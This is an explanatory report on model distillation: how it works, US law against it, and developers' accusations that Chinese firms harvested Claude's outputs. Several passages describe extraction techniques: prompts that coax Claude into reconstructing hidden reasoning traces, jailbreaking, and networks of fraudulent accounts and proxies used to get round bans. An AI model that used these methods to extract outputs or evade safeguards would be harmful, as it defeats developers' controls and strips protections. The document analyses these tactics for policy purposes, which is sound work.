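# Can a norm against distilling frontier AI models hold without legal protection?

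## What is distillation, and what would a norm against it forbid?

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have used it for over a decade, mostly to make small, cheap models that behave much like large, expensive ones. It became contentious when companies began to sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because anyone who can put questions to such a model can train a competing model on its answers. The leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forbid this in their terms of service and have accused several Chinese companies of doing it anyway. They have little legal recourse, but they might be able to rely on a norm, a rule that AI developers follow because other developers expect it of them and will punish anyone who breaks it. Whether such a norm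 could hold depends on what it would forbid, and people use "distillation" to refer to different acts.

### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked with models that sort images and sounds into categories. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible label, and the small probabilities on the wrong labels are informative. In their example, a model is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The label "BMW" alone doesn't contain this information, so Hinton and colleagues trained one model, the student, to match the whole distribution produced by another, the teacher.

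A confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one label, which leaves the student little to learn from the rest. The researchers therefore flattened the distribution with a setting known as the temperature, *T*. If the teacher gives label *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the label's probability is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In an invented example, the scores are 10 for BMW, 3 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot. At the normal temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 99.9%, 0.09% and 0.0006%. At a temperature of 5, they become 75%, 18% and 7%, and the student can now learn that BMWs are more like garbage trucks than like carrots.

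On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's flattened probabilities. In a further trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about the digit only from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

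A language model also produces probabilities, in this case for the next token (a word or a piece of one). A developer can use these probabilities when distilling its own model, but an outsider usually cannot. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes white-box distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities or internal states, from black-box distillation, where it has only the teacher's text. The typical black-box method is to take an existing model as the student and train it further, or fine-tune it, on the teacher's responses.

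Suppose that a distiller, meaning a developer that trains on another company's outputs without permission, sends a teacher model this question: if *a* > 1, what is the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*? The teacher first writes a reasoning trace, the intermediate working that comes before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the Chinese developer's paper on its reasoning model of that name, includes part of a model's trace for this problem. The model squares both sides, arrives at an equation in *x*⁴, then breaks off and goes back over its steps. After the trace comes the answer, (√(4*a* − 3) − 1)/2. The distiller saves the question, trace and answer together as one training record, the format *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) describes for distilling reasoning models.

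The student then reads the question and predicts the teacher's text one token at a time. Wherever it gave a low probability to the token that the teacher actually wrote, the training procedure adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token likelier. For a question *x* and teacher text *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>n</sub>, training lowers the quantity

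$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where *p* is the student's probability. A single record changes very little. DeepSeek used about 800,000 to distil R1 into smaller models of its own, and by the account in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these students outperformed small models that the company had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

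The trace is an especially valuable part of the record. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work and found that those given the exact traces did better than those given summaries. Companies that sell reasoning models typically hide the full trace from users, and distillers try to extract it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude, the company's model, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step.

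A distiller can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The student never has to train on text the teacher wrote. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader, with tasks built on scoring rubrics. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a related method in which the student also learns from feedback on its own answers, but the feedback is derived entirely from text the teacher has written.

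### Ordinary and adversarial distillation

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google distils its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers. Academics often distil commercial models too. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, used OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher for several small open-weight models and another OpenAI model to judge the results. Toner thinks people in the field largely accept such research as long as nobody is using it to build a commercial competitor.

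The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, published its *Issue Brief* on adversarial distillation in February 2026. (A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.) The brief counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under an open model's permissive licence. Adversarial distillation often involves covert or indirect access to the teacher and often breaks the developer's terms of use. The Forum's main worry is that the student may acquire the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests.

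Much of the brief lists distillation techniques. Besides collecting answers and traces, a distiller may ask the teacher to criticize a draft chain of reasoning or to explain in full how it grades an answer. In a more elaborate technique, the distiller trains an additional model to distinguish the teacher's responses from the student's, then trains the student until the additional model can no longer tell them apart. Distillers usually target scientific and mathematical reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, image interpretation, and general problem-solving. The Forum concedes that all these techniques also have benign uses.

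The Forum's two categories leave a wide gap between them. A start-up that pays for an account in its own name and trains a product on the answers has no licence to do so, but it has not hidden anything either. Other definitions disagree about its case. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as "systematic and unauthorized use" of a model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another, which would seem to cover the start-up. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) limits the term "distillation attacks" to covert campaigns on an industrial scale, which would exclude it. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, an essay by a researcher who helped build the Olmo open models, rejects the label altogether. On this view, a few Chinese companies have jailbroken models (tricked them out of their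 restrictions) or abused accounts, and calling that distillation discredits a technique that universities and small companies depend on.

### Why selling access exposes the model

Companies sell their models mainly through an API, a paid interface that lets software send requests to a model and receive its outputs. The developer can keep the parameters on its own servers and decline to reveal the probabilities. It can also withhold the trace, but O'Shei objects that users pay for those tokens and need them to notice when an automated process is going wrong. It cannot withhold the answers that customers are buying, and distillers need those same answers. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhao, 2026) describes a procedure that needs only text containing reasoning from the teacher, and reports that it works with closed API models as well as open ones.

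A single request also isn't enough to identify a distiller. Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt it had received, which told the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. Any consultancy might send the same prompt. Anthropic suspected distillation because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A company that turned away every customer who asks for careful reasoning would lose much of its business, and Toner makes the general point that measures against distillers will also affect legitimate users.

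Toner stresses that distillation can only speed up or skip some stages of building a model, and cannot be used to take an existing one in full. The distiller still needs a base model and the computing power to train it, and its gains depend partly on how many outputs it can collect.

### What makes a rule a norm

A norm is a rule that members of a group expect each other to follow and punish each other for breaking, without going to court. For example, academics have a norm against passing off a colleague's idea as their own. Copyright does not cover ideas, but a scholar who breaks this norm can expect to lose collaborators and invitations, including from people who had no stake in the matter.

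A law differs from a norm in that the state enforces it, even against people who reject it. A contract term binds only the parties who accepted it, and the wronged party has to enforce it by suing or closing the account. Technical barriers, such as identity checks and hidden traces, need nobody's agreement because they make the conduct difficult. All of these can apply to the same act. A developer that registers a thousand accounts under false names to harvest a rival's outputs has broken a contract and got round a barrier, and it may have broken the law. It has violated a norm only if other developers hold the act against it.

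This is why the terms of service do not settle the question. They generally forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, but according to Interconnects, companies have largely not enforced this term. If companies seldom enforce a prohibition and do not hold breaches against one another, it is a contract term but not a norm. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its February 2026 brief that it hoped to help the industry "develop shared norms", which suggests it did not think the industry had them yet. Unlike a contract, a norm could also apply to people who never accepted the terms.

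### Three versions of the norm

A norm against distillation could forbid at least three different things. This division is original to this report, but each version matches a complaint someone in the debate has made.

The *access version* of the norm forbids using false accounts or evading access limits to obtain a model's outputs. It does not restrict what a developer does with those outputs afterwards. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants public policy to adopt this version, arguing that anyone with an account can get ordinary outputs and that the clearest wrong is the deception. The position in Interconnects is much the same.

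The *permission version* forbids training a competing model on another company's outputs without that company's consent. The terms of service already forbid nearly the same thing. This version would protect the developer's investment even against a rival that pays full price under its own name, so it comes closest to an intellectual property right.

The *safeguard version* forbids releasing a distilled model without safeguards comparable to the teacher's, because such a model could endanger the public. Anthropic objected partly on these grounds in October 2026, saying that companies had released distilled models without safeguards in proportion to their capabilities, and that others could use those models to do harm in biology and cybersecurity.

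The same act can break some versions of the norm and not others. The start-up that pays openly and releases a well-guarded product breaks only the permission version. A company that harvests outputs through false accounts and keeps the resulting model for internal use breaks every version except the safeguard one. A developer that distils its own model and publishes the result without its protections wrongs no competitor but breaks the safeguard version. Open-weight models would also struggle to meet the requirement of "comparable" safeguards, because a downloaded model does not include the filters that run on a company's servers, and whoever downloads it can train the refusals away. Read strictly, the safeguard version might rule out open-weight release of any student whose teacher depends on such filters.

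### Hard cases

People post chatbot answers and model-written articles on the public web, and developers gather web pages in bulk to train new models. Nobody evades an access limit on the teacher by doing this. Taken literally, though, the permission version would condemn almost any developer that trains a competing model on recent web text, and a norm that everybody unavoidably breaks can't be used to blame anyone in particular. Restricting it to deliberate collection would excuse the stray forum post and still cover a developer that seeks out published transcripts of one rival's model, but a violation would then depend on intent, which outsiders will find hard to establish. The safeguard version needs a similar restriction, or every model with some machine-written text in its training data would count as distilled.

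*A rival model used only to grade answers.* Whether this counts as distillation depends largely on what the developer does with the grades. *SODA* used its judge to measure how well finished students performed, and nobody would ordinarily call that part of the work distillation. If the grades serve as rewards during training, they shape the student's parameters, and a grade is as much an output of the teacher as a paragraph is. A grade from one to ten carries at most about 3.3 bits of information, but hundreds of thousands of them carry a good deal of the teacher's judgement. The permission version should therefore cover grading that feeds into training and leave evaluation alone. A harder case is a developer that trains ten variants of a model and keeps the one its rival's model graded highest, because the grades then influence the product even though no variant was trained on them.

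*A dataset bought from a third party.* Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls buying other people's conversations with a model "an elusive vector", harder to stop than direct harvesting. The buyer may have no account with the teacher's developer and may never have accepted its terms. If the seller collected the conversations through false accounts, only the seller has broken the access version of the norm, unless it also covers people who knowingly receive such material, as the law does with stolen goods. The buyer clearly breaks the permission version, because the teacher's developer never consented.

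It is harder to decide how far down a chain of data the fault should run. Interconnects describes a common sequence in which a developer uses a GPT model to produce training data for a small tool that converts PDF files into clean text, runs a huge number of documents through the tool, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. Interconnects leaves open whether the final model is "distilled from GPT". The number of steps matters less than whether the teacher's capability passes through them. A sensible permission version would therefore probably not count the final model as distilled, because it learns mainly from the documents. It would have to count the model as distilled if the tool had been writing solutions to mathematics problems in the style of its teacher.

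*Further training of an open-weight model that was itself distilled.* Suppose a start-up downloads a Chinese open-weight model, adapts it for medical records and sells it, and it later emerges that the model's developer had distilled Claude. The start-up deceived nobody, so it has complied with the access version. It also had a licence from the developer, but the developer had no consent from Claude's maker to pass on. If the permission version covers later users of the model, it applies to many people who have done nothing underhand. American companies build on Chinese models, and according to Interconnects, Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight ones. If the permission version covers only the original distiller, anyone can avoid it by waiting for somebody else to distil a model and publish the result. The safeguard version avoids that choice because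 it applies to anyone who releases a model, however many developers have adapted it before. But the start-up can match the teacher's safeguards only if it knows which model the teacher was, and a distiller that used false accounts has a strong reason to hide that.

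## How much protection does the law give against distillation?

American law has no general rule against training one model on another's outputs. A developer that wants to sue a distiller has to rely on law developed for other purposes, such as copyright, patent, trade secret, contract or computer intrusion law. Lee argues in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller gained access to the teacher model and which contract or statute limited that access. Existing law mostly supports this view, because it gives developers little recourse against the training itself and rather more against the deception that often precedes it.

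### Copyright

Copyright protects works by human authors. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that a person who merely prompts an AI system generally hasn't contributed enough to count as the author of the output. *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, an analysis by Hulse, Newby and colleagues from the law firm Fenwick, reports that most courts have taken a similar view. The Office also rejected the argument that the law should change to meet foreign competition, including from companies that distil American models. A customer who heavily shapes or rewrites an answer may own copyright in the result, but this doesn't help the model's developer, because the customer in a distillation campaign is the distiller.

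A developer could argue instead that the student is an unauthorised copy of the teacher. Hulse and colleagues doubt that this argument would succeed. Copyright covers expression, whereas a model consists mainly of numbers, and the student may arrange its numbers in a different architecture. The distiller also never sees the teacher's source code, so it hasn't copied that. The student does acquire a way of doing things, such as solving equations or finding bugs, but the US Copyright Act denies protection to any "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation".

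### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a copyright case whose facts resemble distillation. Thomson Reuters runs Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Westlaw links each headnote to the passage it comes from. The start-up Ross Intelligence wanted to build a competing search engine that would answer plain-language questions with passages from opinions. Anyone may use the opinions, but Ross's system had to learn which passages answered which questions.

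Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages, which the drafters graded from great to irrelevant. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, says the drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The passages they graded "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes, so Ross had in effect trained a student model on Westlaw's answers.

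The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's copying was not fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Competition mattered to the result, since Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose much like Westlaw's and hoped to compete with it directly. Ross ran advertisements comparing the two services, and some law firms switched to it. The court affirmed a lower court's finding of infringement for 2,243 headnotes.

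The Third Circuit's ruling doesn't settle the position of generative AI, which produces new text or images. Judge Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was "not a generative AI", because it only returned passages that judges had already written. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasized this point, but that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test almost immediately whether its reasoning applies more widely. Judge Bibas had set a similar limit in the decision under appeal, *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (2025), writing, "Only non-generative AI is before me today" (quoted in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, 2025).

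The ruling may change. Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider it, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) also criticises the panel's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express the underlying idea.

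Even if the *Thomson Reuters* decision stands, it gives AI developers little to use against distillers. Fair use is a defence to copying protected material, so it matters only once the plaintiff has shown that it owns a copyright. Human editors wrote Westlaw's headnotes, but a chatbot's answers have no author in the sense that copyright requires. The decision is more useful to people who sue AI companies for training on their work, as Madigan (2026) concludes in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners.

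### Patents

Hulse and colleagues are more hopeful about patents, which they suggest may be a "silver bullet". A developer could patent the process of using a novel teacher model, generating outputs from it and training a student on them. It could also claim the student as a product of that process, whatever the student's architecture. Patents are attractive because an injunction could take the student off the market. Hulse and colleagues cite a study in which courts granted a permanent injunction in about four-fifths of the patent suits between competitors that ended in a verdict of infringement.

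Sokhansanj considers patents a poor fit because distillation does not in itself copy a patented implementation, and notes that the frontier developers have not claimed that it infringes their patents. The proposed claim would also be hard to enforce, as Hulse and colleagues partly concede. Hinton and colleagues published the basic method in 2015, so nobody can now patent distillation in general, and the novelty has to lie in the teacher. The developer must then prove that a particular student learned from that teacher. Hulse and colleagues hope that watermarks, detectable patterns in a model's outputs, will one day make this possible. A patent also usually takes years to obtain, and a frontier model may be out of date within months.

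### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A model's parameters can easily qualify. Its answers generally can't because, as Sokhansanj argues, anyone with an account can get them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal statute, also allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made.

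The developers' best reply is that distillers use improper means to acquire the secret, which under the same Act include misrepresentation. A distiller with hundreds of false accounts can learn more about a model than any ordinary customer could. *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* gives this argument some support. Compulife sold life insurance quotes drawn from its own database, and it alleged that competitors had scraped quotes in bulk from a website where the public could look them up. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit allowed the trade secret claim to proceed. On this reasoning, a large collection of information may be a trade secret even if the public can look up each piece of it.

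Sokhansanj thinks the argument extends no further than *Compulife* and so doesn't cover distillation. That case involved a proprietary database and allegations that the defendants had copied software code. Scraping enough quotes also reproduces a large part of the database, whereas distillation doesn't reconstruct anything the developer had stored, because the model generates each answer on request and no number of answers adds up to its parameters.

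A developer would have a better trade secret claim if the distiller had obtained something that the developer withholds from every customer, such as full reasoning traces or token probabilities. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence that distillers had done so. Anthropic reported that distillers have tried, by asking Claude to reconstruct its reasoning. A court might regard such a reconstruction as just another output, since Claude wrote it at a customer's request. A real trace that leaked despite the developer's precautions would look much more like a secret. Sokhansanj also mentions a recent suit that alleged trade secret theft by jailbreaking. Observers thought the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

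### Contract

A customer who accepts a developer's terms of service and then trains a competing model on the outputs has probably broken a contract, but the developer may gain little by proving it. Hulse and colleagues consider it an open question whether a court would award lost profits or order the customer to stop using the competing model. An order to stop using the developer's model would be worth much less, because the developer can close the customer's account itself.

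Another possible claim is trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's belongings. A federal court in California accepted this claim in eBay's 2000 case against Bidder's Edge. The plaintiff usually has to show that the intruder harmed the availability or performance of its computers, which would be difficult for a developer that can't tell when the distillation took place. The usual remedies again concern access to the computers, not what the intruder did with the information.

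A company that buys a teacher model's outputs from someone else may have no contract with the model's developer, but the Ross dispute suggests one way to sue it anyway. Besides copyright infringement, Thomson Reuters accused Ross of tortious interference with contract, which means wrongly causing someone else to break an agreement. The appeal did not concern that claim. An AI developer could try the same claim against a distiller that hired a contractor to harvest outputs, but the developer would normally have to show that the distiller knew about the contract and meant to disrupt it. Someone who buys a ready-made dataset may have had neither that knowledge nor that intent.

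Many of the companies that American developers accuse of distillation are in China, which makes legal claims against them harder to enforce. A court in California can rule against a company in Beijing, but if the company has no assets or staff in the United States, the court has little means of making it pay or delete a model.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. It covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access, and it allows both criminal prosecutions and private lawsuits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a police database in return for money did not violate the Act, because the officer had permission to use the database. The same reasoning protects a customer who opens an account honestly and then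 trains a competing model on the answers, because the customer was entitled to receive the answers despite later misusing them.

The Act does cover using other people's credentials to get past a login and extract protected records. In *United States v. Cuomo*, the defendants did this on a state website that was open to the public, and the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld their convictions.

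Evading a ban is closer to *Cuomo* than to *Van Buren*. While an account is open, the developer permits access and objects only to how the distiller uses the answers. Closing the account withdraws that permission, so a distiller that returns under a false name or through a proxy, an intermediary that hides where its requests come from, is defying the developer's decision to exclude it. Sokhansanj therefore thinks the CFAA is a more promising basis for legal action than trade secret or other intellectual property law. Hulse and colleagues note that courts have continued to issue injunctions against data scrapers since *Van Buren*, but only when the plaintiffs could prove more than a breach of terms. A developer would probably have to show that it had restricted access to authorised users and that the distiller got in without authorisation.

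The argument has gaps. The defendants in *Cuomo* used real people's credentials to reach protected records, but a distiller may invent a customer and see only the answers to its own prompts. The case is also weaker if the distiller gives a false name when it first signs up rather than after a ban, particularly if the developer lets almost anyone register. Anthropic has attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese companies, but that total does not show how many replaced accounts it had already closed.

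### What the government has done

In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum warning of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation by Chinese entities. The Office's director, Michael Kratsios, has also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. 何 reports in the Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026) that the memorandum describes foreign distillation as a threat to national security, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Defend Trade Secrets Act as inadequate against it. The memorandum sets out the government's position but doesn't create an offence or give developers grounds to sue.

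Officials have since made more specific accusations. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (CyberScoop, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). Developers have also relied on public accusations. OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation the same month (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026), but no frontier developer appears to have sued a distiller.

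The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would provide for sanctions and for a public list of companies that carry out distillation attacks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without opposition in April, but it had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. 何 describes two objections from critics. The first is that the bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service to define the offence, and private companies write those terms and can change them whenever they like. Critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. The second is that the bill requires too little evidence before the government lists a company, and critics want the government to publish a summary of the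 evidence for each accusation.

The dispute over the definition is about which version of the norm the law should enforce. As drafted, the bill would use federal sanctions to enforce something close to the permission version, while the critics want sanctions only for the worst violations of the access version.

In October a bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed a milder bill, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, develop guidance on countering distillation attacks (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Guidance could help developers protect their systems, but it would not make distillation unlawful. Congress often attaches other legislation to the annual defence bill, but this year's bill does not appear to address distillation.

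*Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argues that the administration already has several tools it could use against distillation. It recommends using one of them, the Entity List, against Chinese companies linked to distillation. American exporters generally cannot supply foreign organisations on this list without a licence. The Commerce Department can list an organisation for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, so it would not have to show that distillation had broken any other law.

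The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act fits distillation less well, because it authorises sanctions for the theft of trade secrets, and a model's ordinary outputs probably aren't secret. The government could try to get around this by defining distillation as trade secret theft. Sokhansanj warns that this definition would eventually spread to private lawsuits, creating a new property right without public debate on whether it should exist. Sokhansanj also expects sanctions to be more useful as punishment or a tool of foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation.

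### Should developers own their models' outputs?

Congress could close many of these gaps by giving developers a property right in what their models produce. Sokhansanj argues against this in the commentary that the Institute for Law & AI republished, because it would let AI companies control what other people do with text the companies did not write. Companies that have benefited from open-source software, published research and humanity's accumulated writing could then stop others from learning from them. Sokhansanj fears that the result would be fewer open models and an industry dominated by the few companies with the most computing power and user data. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, makes a related complaint about the US government, which defends American companies' training on other people's writing as fair use.

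Sokhansanj would accept stronger measures if distillation proved to be a serious danger to the public, but thinks nobody yet knows how much it contributes to dangerous capabilities. Sokhansanj therefore proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation study whether distillation improves those capabilities and removes safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models would provide the same help anyway.

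People who want stronger tools worry mainly about investment. Hulse and colleagues ask what will keep developers spending billions of dollars on frontier models if competitors can distil the results. Smaller companies could face the same problem. For example, a life sciences company might build the best available model for simulating proteins, and a competitor could then train on the structures that model generates. One of the October bill's sponsors told CyberScoop that it is "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead and that distillation encourages stealing over innovation. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, describes distillation as free-riding. Hansen argues that keeping new technology out of foreign hands would also give American developers more time to make their models safe.

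None of this is a case for a general right in outputs. Hansen wants sanctions, the October bill offers guidance, and Hulse and colleagues recommend patents, which already exist. A general right would expose American start-ups and universities that train on a commercial model's answers to lawsuits at home, while its main target, a distiller in Beijing, would remain about as hard to reach as it is now. Developers have also kept investing in larger and more expensive models during years when competitors could distil them. Sokhansanj has the stronger argument for now, but that could change if distilled models became good and cheap enough to take most of the customers of the models they were distilled from.

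### What the law leaves to a norm

Producing the same model may be lawful or unlawful, depending on how the distiller obtained the training data. The table shows the likely legal position in the United States. The CFAA entries are predictions, because courts have not yet applied the act to distillation.

| Conduct | Likely legal position | Version of the norm that forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Returning under a false name after a ban | Breach of contract, and probably a violation of the CFAA | Access |
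| Using false accounts before any ban | Breach of contract; the CFAA may apply if the developer genuinely restricts who can register | Access |
| Paying openly and training a competing model | Breach of contract, with uncertain remedies | Permission |
| Buying outputs that a third party collected | Probably lawful, unless the buyer knowingly brought about a breach of contract | Permission |
| Building on an open-weight model that someone else distilled | Probably lawful if the builder keeps to the model's licence | Permission, if it covers later users |
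| Releasing a distilled model without comparable safeguards | None of these doctrines forbids it | Safeguard |

The law would therefore support each version of the norm to a different degree. The access version would mostly reinforce the law, and other developers could condemn a violation without first agreeing on who owns a model's outputs. The permission version would have less legal support, since a breach of contract may bring no penalty beyond a closed account, and a buyer of outputs may have no contract with the developer. The safeguard version would get no support from the doctrines that developers might use against distillers, because those doctrines concern the taking of outputs, not the safety of what a company releases.

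A distiller outside the United States may never face trial, even for a clear violation of the CFAA. Unless its own government acts, any penalty would have to come from American sanctions or from other companies refusing to deal with it.

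## Do AI developers keep to such a norm today?

The leading American developers all have contract terms against distillation. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without the company's approval, or to help anyone else do so. OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbid customers to use outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products. However, a customer may train a model that only sorts or labels data, provided it keeps the model to itself, and may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* contains the same ban, also with an exception. Google's terms for the Gemini API and xAI's terms for its Grok models have similar clauses.

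These clauses depend on the customer's promise, not on any claim to own the outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI both assign whatever rights they have in the outputs to the customer.

Anthropic could also recover little money under its contract from a customer who broke the rule. The contract excludes claims for lost profits and caps each side's damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. On that wording, a start-up that spent $50,000 on Claude that year and trained a successful competitor would owe Anthropic at most $50,000. A court might refuse to apply the cap to fraud, and Anthropic could still ask for an injunction. OpenAI lifts its cap for wilful misconduct, which would probably include deliberate distillation.

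### Accusations against Chinese developers

Most of the public evidence that developers break the rule comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts open at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

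Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence. It matched technical records of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behavior from the same customers on their own systems.

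Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the last column gives daily averages.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
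| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

On an average day in that fortnight in July, DeepSeek sent Claude more than five times as many requests as Anthropic had counted in the whole of DeepSeek's earlier campaign. Part of the increase may reflect better detection. But if the figures are roughly right, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not stop after being publicly named in February.

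The totals are not a count of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for help with its engineering and research. The attributions also overlap a little, because some accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In a separate campaign, Zhipu collected answers to cybersecurity problems from another American company's best model and used Claude mainly to grade them. If those grades went into training, Claude served as a teacher model too.

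Two of the seven developers got conversations indirectly. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company that sold access to American models without disclosing its owner. The shell company offered no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that it was set up to collect customers' conversations.

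Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly deceived their own customers as well. Moonshot forwarded some requests to Claude, presented the replies as coming from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 false accounts. DeepSeek did much the same to some people who used its models through other companies' coding tools. One of these users was handling data from a Russian government agency, and the relayed requests exposed working credentials for a government database. Customers like these have a grievance against the distiller even if they don't care about distillation itself.

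### Support from other accusers

OpenAI has made similar accusations since early 2025. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, it said it had taken steps to "protect and harden" its models against distillation, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Google published a report on adversarial distillation in 2026.

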